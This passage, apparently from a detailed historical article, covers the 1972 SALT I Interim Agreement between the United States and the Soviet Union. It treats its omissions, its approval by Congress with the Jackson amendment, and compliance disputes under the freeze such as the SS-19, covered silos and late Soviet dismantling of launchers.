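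The distinction was easy to miss in print because the official American treaty series published all three kinds of statement with the agreement, as the University of North Texas Libraries' catalogue entry for *Limitation of strategic offensive arms* shows. When Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, they also signed the agreed statements and common understandings themselves, in a document that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

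### Heavy missiles and silo size

Article II depended on the difference between light and heavy missiles, but the agreement did not define either. The Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition. On 26 May Smith declared that the United States would regard any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service, the SS-11. The statement was unilateral, so a new Soviet missile could exceed the American limit without breaking the agreement.

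A limit on missile size had seemed within reach on 23 May, when Brezhnev told Nixon that modernisation should involve no significant increase in "either silo or missile" and Nixon agreed. But by 25 May Kissinger was telling Gromyko that the United States had not insisted on a volume limit, and the final text restricts only the silo. Brezhnev may have thought limiting the silo was enough. According to a transcript that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, he said on 23 May, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," and Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

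The rule on silos had loosened too. On 24 May the Soviet side offered a text under which silos would not grow at all, and Kissinger accepted it the next day. Gromyko then proposed "not be substantially increased" and called it a concession. Kissinger retorted that Gromyko was withdrawing from an agreed position. The two sides settled on "significantly", which they agreed meant 10–15 per cent.

Even the percentage was open to dispute, because it is a range and does not specify which dimension it applies to. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 per cent wider adds about 32 per cent to its volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32). Making it 15 per cent deeper as well brings the increase to about 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Soviet side later offered to set the limit at 32 per cent of volume, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. The SALT II treaty eventually defined a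 heavy ICBM by weight, as any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

### Weapons outside the count

Article I covered only "fixed" ICBM launchers, which left out mobile ones. The Americans wanted to ban mobile launchers because they are difficult to count. The Soviet side replied that neither country had any, so there was nothing to freeze, and it also opposed a ban in a later agreement. On 20 May the American delegation withdrew its proposal and declared that deploying mobile ICBMs during the freeze would be "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. This too was only a unilateral statement. Nixon confirmed to Brezhnev that he was dropping the subject, and added that some of his people thought the Soviets already had such missiles.

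The agreement left out heavy bombers because the two governments could not agree on which aircraft were strategic. The omission favoured the United States, which had more than twice as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union. According to briefing notes from Kissinger's office, about 280 American B-52s would be able to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each. That makes 5,600 missiles in theory, more than three times the number of American launchers under the freeze.

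Britain and France had missile submarines, and the Soviet Union wanted to count them on the American side. In his unilateral statement of 17 May, Semenov accepted up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies together. This meant the 41 American boats with their 656 launchers, plus nine allied boats with 144. If the allies built more, he said, the Soviet Union could add the same number. But the protocol allows the United States 44 submarines, which with the nine allied boats would make 53, three more than Semenov's total. The difference had no practical effect because Nixon had privately promised not to build the extra three. Before the summit, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* explained that Washington could not acknowledge in any agreement that British and French submarines were relevant to SALT. Smith rejected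 Semenov's claim on 24 May and again on the day of the signing.

Warheads were the omission that made the most difference to American plans. Kissinger's office expected Minuteman III to raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100. If the Soviets deployed MIRVs widely, the United States could put nearly 1,000 more warheads on the remaining Minuteman missiles, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on its submarines by accepting a shorter range. Article IV allowed all of this, as well as an equivalent Soviet programme.

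The agreement did not limit accuracy either. In the autumn of 1972, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a Soviet first strike on the Minuteman silos would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", partly because of the SS-9's estimated accuracy. Officials in the office of the Secretary of Defense worried about improvements in guidance. A more accurate warhead can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion, so it needs less throw-weight. They argued that limits on yield or throw-weight could not protect the silos for long without a limit on accuracy.

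Work on future weapons also continued. On 23 May Brezhnev brought up a *Washington Post* report that the United States was planning ten large submarines with 24 missiles each. Kissinger told him that the first would not enter service until 1979, after the freeze had ended. If any came earlier, the ceiling would apply and the United States would retire three existing submarines for every two new ones, since each group carried 48 missiles. Brezhnev replied that the United States evidently wanted superiority by the time the agreement ended, and that the Soviet Union would not allow it.

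## Approval by Congress without a Senate treaty vote, May–October 1972

The Interim Agreement did not bind either country when Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. Nixon needed approval from Congress before he could send Moscow a written notice of acceptance. The two governments exchanged notices on 3 October, 130 days after the signing. The Soviet Union could have started building many silos and submarines in that time.

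### The standstill and section 33

The delegations had dealt with this gap before the summit. On 6 May Semenov said the Soviet side was prepared to observe both accords from the day of signature. The American delegation agreed on 20 May and added its understanding that, while approval was pending, neither side would take any action the accords would prohibit once in force. Either government could end this standstill by notifying the other that it did not intend to ratify or accept the accords.

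Article I prohibits new silos only after 1 July 1972, so a silo begun in June would not strictly have broken it. William Rogers, the secretary of state, acknowledged the July date in the State Department's letter of 10 June submitting the accords to Nixon. He then cited the standstill, apparently to show that it covered June as well.

The Interim Agreement affected no American missile programme, but the ABM Treaty would ban the missile-defence complex being built near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, ordered work there to stop within three weeks of the signing.

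Even the standstill raised a legal problem. Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars any action that would oblige the United States "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its armed forces or armaments, except under the president's treaty-making power or when Congress authorises it by further legislation. The standstill obliged the United States to limit its armaments, and neither house had yet voted. The White House asked the Justice Department whether this broke the law. The same question arose again when the freeze ran out in 1977.

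Ralph Erickson, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, replied on 12 June in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972). He had not seen the text of the standstill and worked from a summary. He conceded there was a "technical argument" that the standstill breached section 33, but concluded it did not. His main reason was that Congress had written the restriction to prevent a president from limiting arms on his own, and Nixon was openly asking Congress to approve the standstill.

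Erickson also relied on international law. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force. The United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, so Erickson cited the article as a statement of existing custom. American courts avoid reading a statute in a way that violates international law if another reading is possible, and Erickson thought one was possible for Section 33. The section permits limits made "pursuant to the treaty making power", which is broader than limits contained in a treaty. The president alone negotiates treaties, and Erickson argued that the president could also make temporary arrangements to protect a treaty while it awaited approval.

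That argument fits the ABM Treaty better than the Interim Agreement, which Nixon deliberately chose not to submit as a treaty. Article 18 is also narrower than the standstill. It forbids acts that would defeat the purpose of a pending agreement, while the standstill ruled out everything the agreement would prohibit, even one new silo. The argument from Congress's purpose is the strongest of the three, but it works only if the president goes to Congress promptly.

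Erickson then considered whether Nixon could halt work that Congress had already funded. Contractors could not easily prevent this, because defence contracts normally let the government cancel at its convenience. He found nothing in the laws funding the Malmstrom site that required the government to spend the money. Even if Congress had required it, he thought the president could refuse on grounds of defence and foreign policy, as Harry Truman had done in 1949 with $614 million that Congress had voted for a larger air force. Erickson admitted that the Supreme Court had never settled the point. Congress restricted such refusals in 1974, so a president could not rely on this part of the opinion today.

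### Two accords, two routes

Rogers explained only briefly why the ABM Treaty went to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement to both houses. The Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply while the two countries negotiated a treaty with more complete limits. On that view, ordinary legislation was enough for a five-year measure, but a permanent commitment needed the full treaty procedure. It also followed that the fuller agreement should come back to the Senate as a treaty, and J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said he understood that it would.

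Nixon could not have bypassed Congress altogether. Thomas Morgan, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the House on 18 August that section 33 required either a treaty or legislation (Congressional Record, 1972). Some members welcomed the chance to vote. Claude Pepper of Florida said he would have liked the House to vote on the ABM Treaty too.

At full attendance, a treaty needs a two-thirds majority of 67 senators, while a joint resolution needs simple majorities of 51 senators and 218 representatives. Thirty-four senators can therefore defeat a treaty but cannot vote down a joint resolution.

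The lower threshold made no difference. Morgan told the House how the Senate had voted on the ABM Treaty. Voteview's roll-call database lists the first House vote on the Interim Agreement as *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*.

| Date, 1972 | Vote | For–against | Share in favour | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate consents to ABM Treaty | 88–2 | 98% | two thirds |
| 18 August | House passes resolution on Interim Agreement | 330–7 | 98% | simple |
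| 14 September | Senate ends debate on Interim Agreement | 76–15 | 84% | two thirds |
| 14 September | Senate adopts Jackson amendment | 56–35 | 62% | simple |
| 25 September | House accepts Senate's version | 308–4 | 99% | simple |

The two-house route was also slower. The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty 69 days after the two agreements were signed, but the resolution on the Interim Agreement did not become law until 127 days after the signing. The House had tried to move quickly, and Morgan's committee approved the resolution by 23 votes to 1. The committee removed the preamble, hoping to avoid a conference with the Senate and finish before the summer recess, so that new talks with the Soviet Union could open in October. The House allowed one hour of general debate, and a member complained that hardly anyone was present.

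The delay came in the Senate, where members could not agree on a time limit for debating an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, Republican leader Hugh Scott told reporters, according to a transcript in the Ford Library. On 14 September the Senate voted to cut off debate. This required two thirds of those voting, so the Interim Agreement had to meet a two-thirds threshold even without a treaty vote. The motion passed with 15 more votes than it needed.

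### Could other weapons make up for fewer launchers?

Congress argued mainly about the ceilings, which left the Soviet Union with 648 more missile launchers than the United States. According to an assessment in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American defence think tank, supporters defended the ceilings by comparing them with the forces the Soviet Union would probably have had after five years without an agreement. They deliberately avoided a comparison with the balance at the start of the talks, when the United States had been ahead. William Mailliard, the senior Republican on Morgan's committee, said that without a freeze the Soviet Union would probably have had over 2,000 ICBMs by mid-1977, against just over 1,000 American ones. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, estimated that matching the Soviet programme would cost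 an extra $2 billion a year.

This case depends on a forecast, and Mailliard's figure may have been too high because new Soviet ICBM deployments had already fallen sharply by 1972. His argument is stronger for submarines, which the Soviet Union was still adding at a steady rate.

Supporters also listed American advantages that the launcher count left out. Morgan pointed to forward bases, better technology and the bomber fleet, and Mailliard to bombers and warheads. Norris and colleagues count 457 American and 157 Soviet bombers in 1972, and adding these to the ceilings cuts the Soviet lead from 648 to 348. The United States led in warheads, with more than twice as many as the Soviet Union.

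It was awkward for an American senator to cite forward bases as compensation, because the United States had refused throughout the talks to count its aircraft in Europe and on carriers. A senator who cited them came close to accepting the Soviet position that these aircraft should count. Jackson made this point in the debate of 14 September (Congressional Record, 1972). He also argued that these forces protected allies who took no part in the talks.

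Jackson's main objection to the other offsets was that they would not last. The American lead in MIRVs was temporary, he said, because the Soviet Union could still develop its own, while a Soviet lead in launchers and throw-weight would be permanent if written into a treaty. He accepted that a technological lead might be tolerable compensation in an interim agreement, but called it intolerable as the basis for a treaty. His argument was therefore mostly about the next agreement, and as an argument about that agreement it is hard to answer. Fulbright replied that the United States still had more deliverable destructive power overall. That depended on the measure used, since Moorer told the Senate six months later that the Soviet Union was far ahead in total explosive power.

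Some members of the House had other doubts. Samuel Stratton of New York pointed out that the agreement did not cover Soviet submarines armed with cruise missiles. The missiles' range was only about 300 miles, but he thought they could hit most major American coastal cities, while the big Soviet cities were too far inland for the United States to do the same. He voted for the agreement anyway because he thought the country would be worse off without it. Clarence Long of Maryland also supported it but was unhappy about verification. When he had asked Laird whether the United States could detect violations, Laird had told him to take his word for it. John Rousselot of California opposed the agreement, citing a Senate staff study which claimed that Moscow had broken 24 of 25 agreements made at summits since 1943.

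### The Jackson amendment

Jackson's amendment left the freeze unchanged. It states that Congress "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American "levels of intercontinental strategic forces" below the limits it set for the Soviet Union. The model was the ABM Treaty, which gave both countries the same number of sites and interceptors. The enacted text is on page 747 of volume 86 of the *Statutes at Large*, the official collection of American laws.

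"Equality" here meant a minimum for the United States, since a treaty that gave it higher limits than the Soviet Union would satisfy the wording. The text also doesn't specify which forces to count. Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, told the Senate that Jackson counted ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers, with allowance for throw-weight. Jackson excluded forward-based aircraft and wanted equal numbers regardless of any advantage either side had in accuracy, reliability or number of warheads.

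The amendment also endorsed Smith's unilateral statement of 9 May, which tied the ABM Treaty to a fuller accord within five years. Its wording was narrower, covering only a failure to agree that also threatened the survival of American deterrent forces. It ended by declaring that the success of the accords depended on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation.

Fulbright offered a substitute calling for negotiations on the basis of "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking account of all relevant factors of quality and quantity. Jackson objected that the three words did not mean the same thing and that "overall" would bring in the forward-based aircraft. He added that nobody could verify limits on qualities such as accuracy. That was a reasonable objection, but his own measure had a similar weakness, because satellites could count silos but throw-weight had to be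 estimated from intelligence about each missile.

"Sufficiency" was Nixon's own term. He and Kissinger had chosen it, partly for its vagueness, because they expected Congress to block anything that sounded like a bid for superiority, according to Pry and Hostyn's *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the U.S., 1970-80* (2010). Fulbright was now using the president's term against an amendment the president supported. Pry and Hostyn also describe the Congress of the 1970s as dominated by people who thought superiority was meaningless in the nuclear age, but the vote on the Jackson amendment suggests that by September 1972 many senators already cared about the number of weapons each side had.

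The White House backed Jackson's amendment but not all of his explanation of it. On 9 August Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that the United States did not endorse Jackson's claim that the amendment kept European nuclear forces out of future talks, and that this was a matter for the negotiators. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, put in the Congressional Record a *Baltimore Sun* editorial that found it odd that the White House was backing Jackson to mollify hardline critics of its own agreement.

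Jacob Javits, a Republican from New York, opposed Jackson's amendment because he did not want to commit to equality in one kind of weapon for the next five years. He said a tennis player should not play his opponent's game. He also said the fate of the Interim Agreement did not depend on the amendment. The Senate did not accept Fulbright's substitute, and it adopted Jackson's text by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview.

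The amendment could not bind Nixon or his successors, and it placed no obligation on the Soviet Union. But a future treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and 56 senators had voted for a standard for judging it, 22 more than the 34 needed to defeat it. The joint resolution made the temporary freeze easy to pass, but also gave senators an early chance to set terms for what would replace it.

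### New weapons alongside the freeze

Laird and the military chiefs tied their support for the accords to continued work on weapons that the Interim Agreement did not restrict. The two largest programmes were Trident, the new missile submarine that Brezhnev had complained about in Moscow, and the B-1, a long-range bomber intended to replace the B-52. The Pentagon also wanted money to start developing a submarine-launched cruise missile, and the administration requested funds for more accurate and more powerful missile warheads. Moorer told Morgan's committee that the Joint Chiefs fully supported the accords. Laird told it that the United States could expect a lasting agreement on offensive weapons only if it bargained from sufficient strength.

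Nixon asked Congress to approve the accords and to fund Trident and the B-1. He said that Brezhnev had made it "absolutely clear" that the Soviet Union would continue with programmes that the accords did not limit. Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* reported that well-placed Soviet sources accused Nixon of exaggerating Brezhnev's remarks, while American sources supported Nixon's account. Brezhnev had told Nixon in May that he would not allow the United States to gain superiority by the end of the freeze, so Nixon's account is at least plausible.

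Critics thought the extra spending defeated the purpose of the accords. Michael Harrington of Massachusetts voted for the resolution but objected to a Defense Department request for an additional $110 million, which he said the accords had prompted. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned that it would be "ironic indeed" if an arms limitation agreement spurred new arms. Another Senate text in the Congressional Record proposed that both countries show "comparable self-restraint" in weapons that the accords did not cover.

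Laird estimated the savings at $9.9 billion through 1981, in 1968 prices, which was more than the extra request. Most of this came from the ABM Treaty. The Interim Agreement saved the United States nothing directly, because the country had no new launchers under construction. By the time the House voted, both houses had approved the two biggest programmes, Trident and the B-1, though the Senate had refused money for an ABM site around Washington.

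### Signature and acceptance

The House passed the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 votes to 4, according to Voteview, and Nixon signed it into law on 30 September as Public Law 92-448. The law's opening passage endorsed parts of a declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed on 29 May (U.S. Congress, 1972). In that declaration, the two leaders recognised each other's security interests "based on the principle of equality" and renounced attempts to gain unilateral advantage. The law therefore endorsed equality both as a diplomatic principle and as Jackson's demand for equal numbers.

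Both houses of Congress approved the Interim Agreement and authorised the president to accept it. Histories often claim, wrongly, that the Senate "ratified" it. Even with a treaty, the Senate only gives its advice and consent, and the president then ratifies. The confusion goes back to 1972. The Congressional Record shows that Dante Fascell of Florida told the House it was being asked for "ratification and approval", and that a senator reviewing the session's work counted the "SALT Agreement" among 19 treaties. Nixon described it more carefully at the signing ceremony, calling it an "executive agreement" and saying it was not a treaty that ended a war, although he signed the resolution in the White House's Treaty Room, a choice he explained in his remarks (Nixon (1972), *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*).

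The Soviet constitution gave the power to ratify treaties to the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, a small standing body that acted for the legislature between sessions and had no opposition party to persuade. Rousselot passed on a colleague's worry that a new party leader might disown the agreement, because Brezhnev had signed as general secretary of the Communist Party and not as head of the government. The exchange of notices on 3 October met that concern, at least formally, because each government then accepted the agreement in writing. The ABM Treaty entered into force the same day, and the Interim Agreement replaced the standstill and began its five-year term.

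## Warhead growth and compliance disputes under the freeze, 1972–1977

From October 1972 to October 1977, the United States kept the 1,710 missile launchers it had when Nixon signed the Interim Agreement and added roughly 3,000 warheads to them. The agreement allowed this because it limited only launchers, and the two sides had failed to agree on a MIRV ban in 1970. The Soviet Union also added warheads a few years later, using larger missiles. One of these, the SS-19, caused the best-known dispute over Soviet compliance.

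### More warheads on the same American launchers

The US Air Force replaced 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III. The Navy converted 31 of its 41 missile submarines to carry Poseidon missiles, which gave it 496 Poseidon launchers at 16 per submarine. In the table, each older missile counts as one warhead and each Poseidon as ten.

| | Launchers converted | Warheads before | Warheads after | Net gain |
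|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 550 × 1 = 550 | 550 × 3 = 1,650 | 1,100 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 496 × 1 = 496 | 496 × 10 = 4,960 | 4,464 |
| Both | 1,046 | 1,046 | 6,610 | 5,564 |

Conversion multiplied the warheads on these launchers by more than six, and submarines accounted for four fifths of the gain.

Both programmes began before the freeze, so only part of this growth occurred under it. The yearly tables of Norris and colleagues show 600 more American ICBM warheads in 1972 than in 1969, which corresponds to 300 Minuteman IIIs with two extra warheads each. Their submarine total for 1972 implies 192 converted tubes. That left 250 Minuteman launchers and 304 tubes to convert, which added 500 warheads on land (250 × 2) and 2,736 at sea (304 × 9), or 3,236 in all. American missile warheads rose from 4,028 at the end of 1972 to about 7,260 when the conversions were complete, around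 the end of the freeze.

By 1977, American missiles alone carried nearly as many warheads as the entire American force, including bombers, had carried in 1972 (7,601). The increase since 1972 was larger than the whole Soviet arsenal had been that year (2,573 warheads). The Soviet total for 1977 is less certain because it depends on how many warheads each new missile carried.

### Larger Soviet missiles in converted silos

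The Soviet Union acquired MIRVs with three new ICBMs. The SS-17 and SS-19 went into converted silos that had held the light SS-11, and the SS-18 replaced the heavy SS-9. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig describes the growth in ICBM warheads as central to the Soviet modernisation effort and attributes that growth to MIRVs.

The SS-17 carried up to four warheads and the SS-19 up to six, so putting SS-19s into a hundred SS-11 silos could add 500 warheads without changing the launcher count. The Soviets gained more warheads per silo than the Americans, whose Minuteman III added only two. Moorer and Jackson had warned about this advantage in throw-weight.

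The Soviet Union took some time to use that advantage. Soviet engineers first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, and by early 1975 American intelligence had established that it was replacing the SS-11. The Minuteman III had entered service in August 1970, so for about four and a half years the United States was the only country with MIRVs on its ICBMs. *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance*, an American intelligence report from November 1976, states that in the mid-1960s the United States had led by a wide margin on every simple numerical measure. It describes the years since then as a period of dramatic change in both the balance and how people perceived it.

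### How much missile fits in a silo

The SS-19 was much bigger than the SS-11, the missile it replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative American think tank, puts the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 at about 100, an increase of 45 per cent. Yet the two governments had agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15 per cent.

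These figures can be reconciled because volume grows faster than width. The last column below shows how large an SS-11 would be if it grew in proportion to its silo.

| Change in the silo | Silo volume | SS-11 enlarged in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% deeper | +15% | 79 m³ |
| 15% wider | +32% | 91 m³ |
| 15% wider and deeper | +52% | 105 m³ |

A missile needs to grow by only about 13 per cent in each dimension to become 45 per cent larger in volume, so an SS-19 fits within the most generous reading of the rule. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, told Congress in 1972 that the rule allowed 15 per cent growth in one dimension, or possibly a combination of the two, but not 15 per cent in both. On his reading, a missile enlarged proportionally could reach only about 91 cubic metres. The agreed wording does not make clear which reading is correct.

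A missile can grow without a matching increase in the size of its silo, because the silo has empty space around the missile. This space lets exhaust escape when the engines ignite inside the silo. In a "cold launch", compressed gas pushes the missile out before the engines ignite, so the missile can fill more of the silo. The Heritage Foundation quotes an estimate by the defence analyst Colin Gray that this technique could increase the usable diameter by up to 50%. At the same length, a 50% increase in diameter would multiply the missile's volume by 2.25 (1.5²). The SS-17 used a cold launch, while the SS-19 ignited conventionally, inside its silo.

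American intelligence did not detect any silo enlarged beyond the 10–15 per cent limit, and larger missiles went in anyway.

### The SS-19 and the missing definition

Article IV permitted replacing SS-11s with SS-19s if the SS-19 was a light missile, but each SS-19 placed in an SS-11 silo breached Article II if it was heavy. The only test was Smith's unilateral statement, which used the SS-11's volume as the benchmark.

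Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, discussed the case at a closed hearing in September 1979, later declassified as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said that the Soviet negotiators had known the size of the SS-19 and had no intention of accepting a limit of about 70 cubic metres, which would have made it illegal, so the American statement was unilateral. American negotiators also had some warning, because a Soviet adviser had indicated to an American adviser that new missiles were coming and would probably be larger. This was not an official Soviet position, and it contained no promise to stay below any limit.

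Graybeal defended the silo rule as an answer to the main American worry in 1972, the SS-9. The rule prevented the Soviet Union from putting SS-9s into SS-11 silos. It did not stop a missile of intermediate size, and he thought "no one should have dreamed" that it would. But members of Congress could reasonably have expected more. While he was commissioner, they had asked him whether the SS-19 at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", and he acknowledged that some official explanations in 1972 had suggested that the unilateral statement and other measures controlled the problem.

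The United States did not raise the SS-19 with the Soviet Union until early 1975, nearly two years after the first test. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that analysts at first could not measure the missile's volume with any precision. Officials then debated how to raise the issue. When they took it to the Commission, they complained that the missile was inconsistent with the unilateral statement but did not allege a breach of Article II. The Soviet side pointed out that it had never accepted that statement.

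The Commission soon stopped discussing the SS-19 because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition of a heavy missile. Graybeal thought that arguing the point in two places would probably make the United States "buy the same horse twice". The SALT II treaty of 1979 made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles, so the missile that Washington had wanted to call heavy counted as light. By then, the Soviet Union had already built what the definition was supposed to prevent.

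Even then, Senator John Glenn of Ohio worried that his government was repeating its mistake. The American figures for the new limit, 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, came from a statement about the limits the United States would apply to its own new missile. The Soviet side had neither accepted nor rejected them. Some officials had told the Senate that Soviet silence meant consent, but Graybeal said it did not.

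### How the Commission handled complaints

The Standing Consultative Commission began work in Geneva on 30 May 1973 and met at least twice a year. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commissioners could exchange messages between sessions, and either could call an extra session. The rules required them to keep the proceedings private unless both agreed otherwise. Graybeal said the negotiating record showed that this rule did not give either commissioner a veto over his own government.

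Most of the Commission's work was practical. In July 1974 Kissinger and Gromyko signed detailed procedures it had prepared for dismantling old launchers. Complaints about compliance began in early 1975 at a special session that Washington had requested. An American complaint started with an intelligence finding. Officials from several agencies then reviewed the evidence and the risk of exposing its source, and the president decided whether to raise the complaint in Geneva. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that complaints took up only a small part of the Commission's time, split about evenly between American and Soviet complaints. If Soviet activities drew too much attention, the Soviet side would find an American activity to complain about.

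Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. Three of the American complaints concerned the ABM Treaty, including the one he considered the most important of all, that in 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union appeared to have used a radar from its SA-5 air defence system to track ballistic missiles in flight. This might have been a first step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Soviet side denied testing it for that purpose, and the activity stopped shortly after the Americans raised it.

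Both American commissioners said privacy made these exchanges franker, because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous activity before anyone outside called it a violation. Edmund Muskie thought privacy also had a drawback, because people who heard specific accusations in the press and only general reassurances from the president would be more inclined to believe the accusations.

### The special-purpose silos

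In 1973 American satellites showed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. The Heritage Foundation puts the number at about 150. If they had been missile launchers, they would have broken the ban on new silos and added about 9 per cent to the Soviet ICBM total.

The Americans had reason to suspect that the Soviet silos were missile launchers, because the structures were cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like that of a launcher. The Soviet commissioner said they were hardened posts from which crews would control launches. The Americans kept asking through 1975 and 1976 while they gathered more intelligence, then concluded that the silos were launch-control posts and closed the matter early in 1977.

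The critics largely accepted this. The Heritage study called it implausible that Moscow would risk 150 illegal missiles when it knew the United States would see them. The study still raised the possibility that the new structures might later be adapted for missiles, and questioned whether the Soviet Union had properly dismantled the control posts they replaced. No one showed that the Soviet Union had put a missile in any of the new structures. The case also shows a limit of satellite counting, since photographs revealed the structures in 1973 but it took about four years to settle what they were.

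### Covers over shipyards and silos

Article V's ban on deliberate concealment did not apply to existing construction and overhaul practices. The two governments accused each other of concealment, and both responded that they were doing ordinary work.

According to the State Department's compliance report of July 1979, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with the hearing, Soviet concealment around strategic weapons increased substantially during 1974. This did not prevent the United States from checking compliance, but American officials feared it would if the concealment kept spreading. They raised the issue with the Soviets, and early in 1975 they concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding.

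The Heritage Foundation thought this conclusion evasive, because a practice that has stopped expanding may still continue. It cited reports that Soviet workers had put canvas covers and planking over large parts of the submarine yards at Severomorsk, in the far north, and that similar covers had appeared at Khabarovsk in Siberia. The Soviets replied that covering work areas was a long-standing construction practice. If so, the exemption protected it, and the American unilateral statement about submarines could not narrow the exemption, because both sides had signed it.

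In early 1977 American intelligence saw a large net over a test launcher that Soviet crews were converting. In the SALT II talks, American negotiators argued that a cover could impede verification even at a test range, because it could hide an illegal increase in the size of a silo. The Soviet side said the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net. The critics suspected that the crews had by then finished whatever they wanted to hide, but offered no direct evidence.

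Moscow had a similar complaint about the United States. American crews had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman silos since 1962 to keep out the weather. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they modernised and hardened the silos. Between four and twelve shelters were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet commissioner called this deliberate concealment and wanted it to stop. The American side replied that the shelters were only meant to keep out the weather.

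Graybeal thought this was the one legitimate Soviet complaint. The exemption was also a weak defence of the new shelters, because it covered practices current in 1972, and these shelters were introduced in 1973 and were almost four times the size of the earlier ones. Early in 1977 the United States cut their area by nearly half. The Soviet side said they still blocked its view, and in November 1978 it added that they made it harder to tell a silo for the single-warhead Minuteman II from one for the Minuteman III. This mattered because SALT II was going to count missiles with MIRVs separately. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two governments agreed in SALT II that neither would cover its ICBM silos in a way that impeded verification.

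### Late dismantling in 1976

The clearest Soviet failure to comply involved dismantling old launchers. For each submarine launcher it added beyond 740, the Soviet Union had to retire an old launcher. The procedures of July 1974 required it to finish dismantling the old launcher within four months of the replacement submarine leaving port for sea trials.

The Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51 launchers by early 1976. American officials could see that it would be late and were preparing to raise the matter when the Soviet side admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until it had. The State Department's report of July 1979 says that it kept both commitments.

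Jack Anderson, a newspaper columnist, gave a different account in the *Washington Post* in September 1979, citing CIA documents. He wrote that Moscow had blamed winter weather for the delay, although the cold had not stopped it from building silos. He also wrote that Moscow had falsely claimed in June to have finished, and did not finish until October. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets had given technical reasons and "did eventually get back on schedule". The executive branch deleted parts of the officials' answers before publication, and the published record does not show which date was right.

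Anderson also claimed that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit of 740 in August 1975. This was misleading because the ceiling was 950, and 740 was the point at which replacements had to start. McCrory told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the Soviet side had reported 23 launchers beyond 740 when American analysts expected it to report six. By then it had begun dismantling 34 old launchers, more than required. The analysts checked the Soviet figure and found it correct.

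Graybeal called the 1976 delay in dismantling a clear violation of the procedures, and the only one he knew of. McCrory said it did not violate the agreement itself, because the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed. Muskie asked whether the procedures simply defined what the agreement required. He had the better legal argument, because the agreed statements of 1972 required the Soviet Union to finish dismantling within an agreed period, which the two governments had set at four months.

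The late dismantling had little military importance. The American negotiators had designed the procedures so that restoring an old launcher would take longer than building a new one, and they had obtained about 80 per cent of what they first asked for. According to the State Department, the launchers whose dismantling was late or incomplete could not fire missiles or return to service quickly. They were also for the old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles.

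The Heritage study also reported that in 1978, after the five-year term had ended, the Soviet Union had 64 missile submarines at sea, two above the limit of 62. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats had not yet begun sea trials and so did not count. The two accounts differ on the status of these boats, and compliance depended on when a submarine began to count toward the limit.

The Soviet side responded to the American interest in dismantling by complaining about 177 empty launchers for the Atlas and Titan I, missiles the United States had retired by the end of 1966. Some of the launchers had been sold, and Frank Church, the committee's chairman, said that one in his state of Idaho held pesticides and other poisons. The Americans supplied details to show that they could not easily reactivate the launchers. Discussion stopped in mid-1975, though the Soviet side did not formally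 drop the issue until SALT II excluded the launchers. Graybeal believed the Soviets had raised it mainly to match the American complaints. Buchheim was more sympathetic, pointing out that Americans saw nothing wrong with setting aside 177 launchers, some largely intact, "because we are the good guys".

### The official findings and the critics

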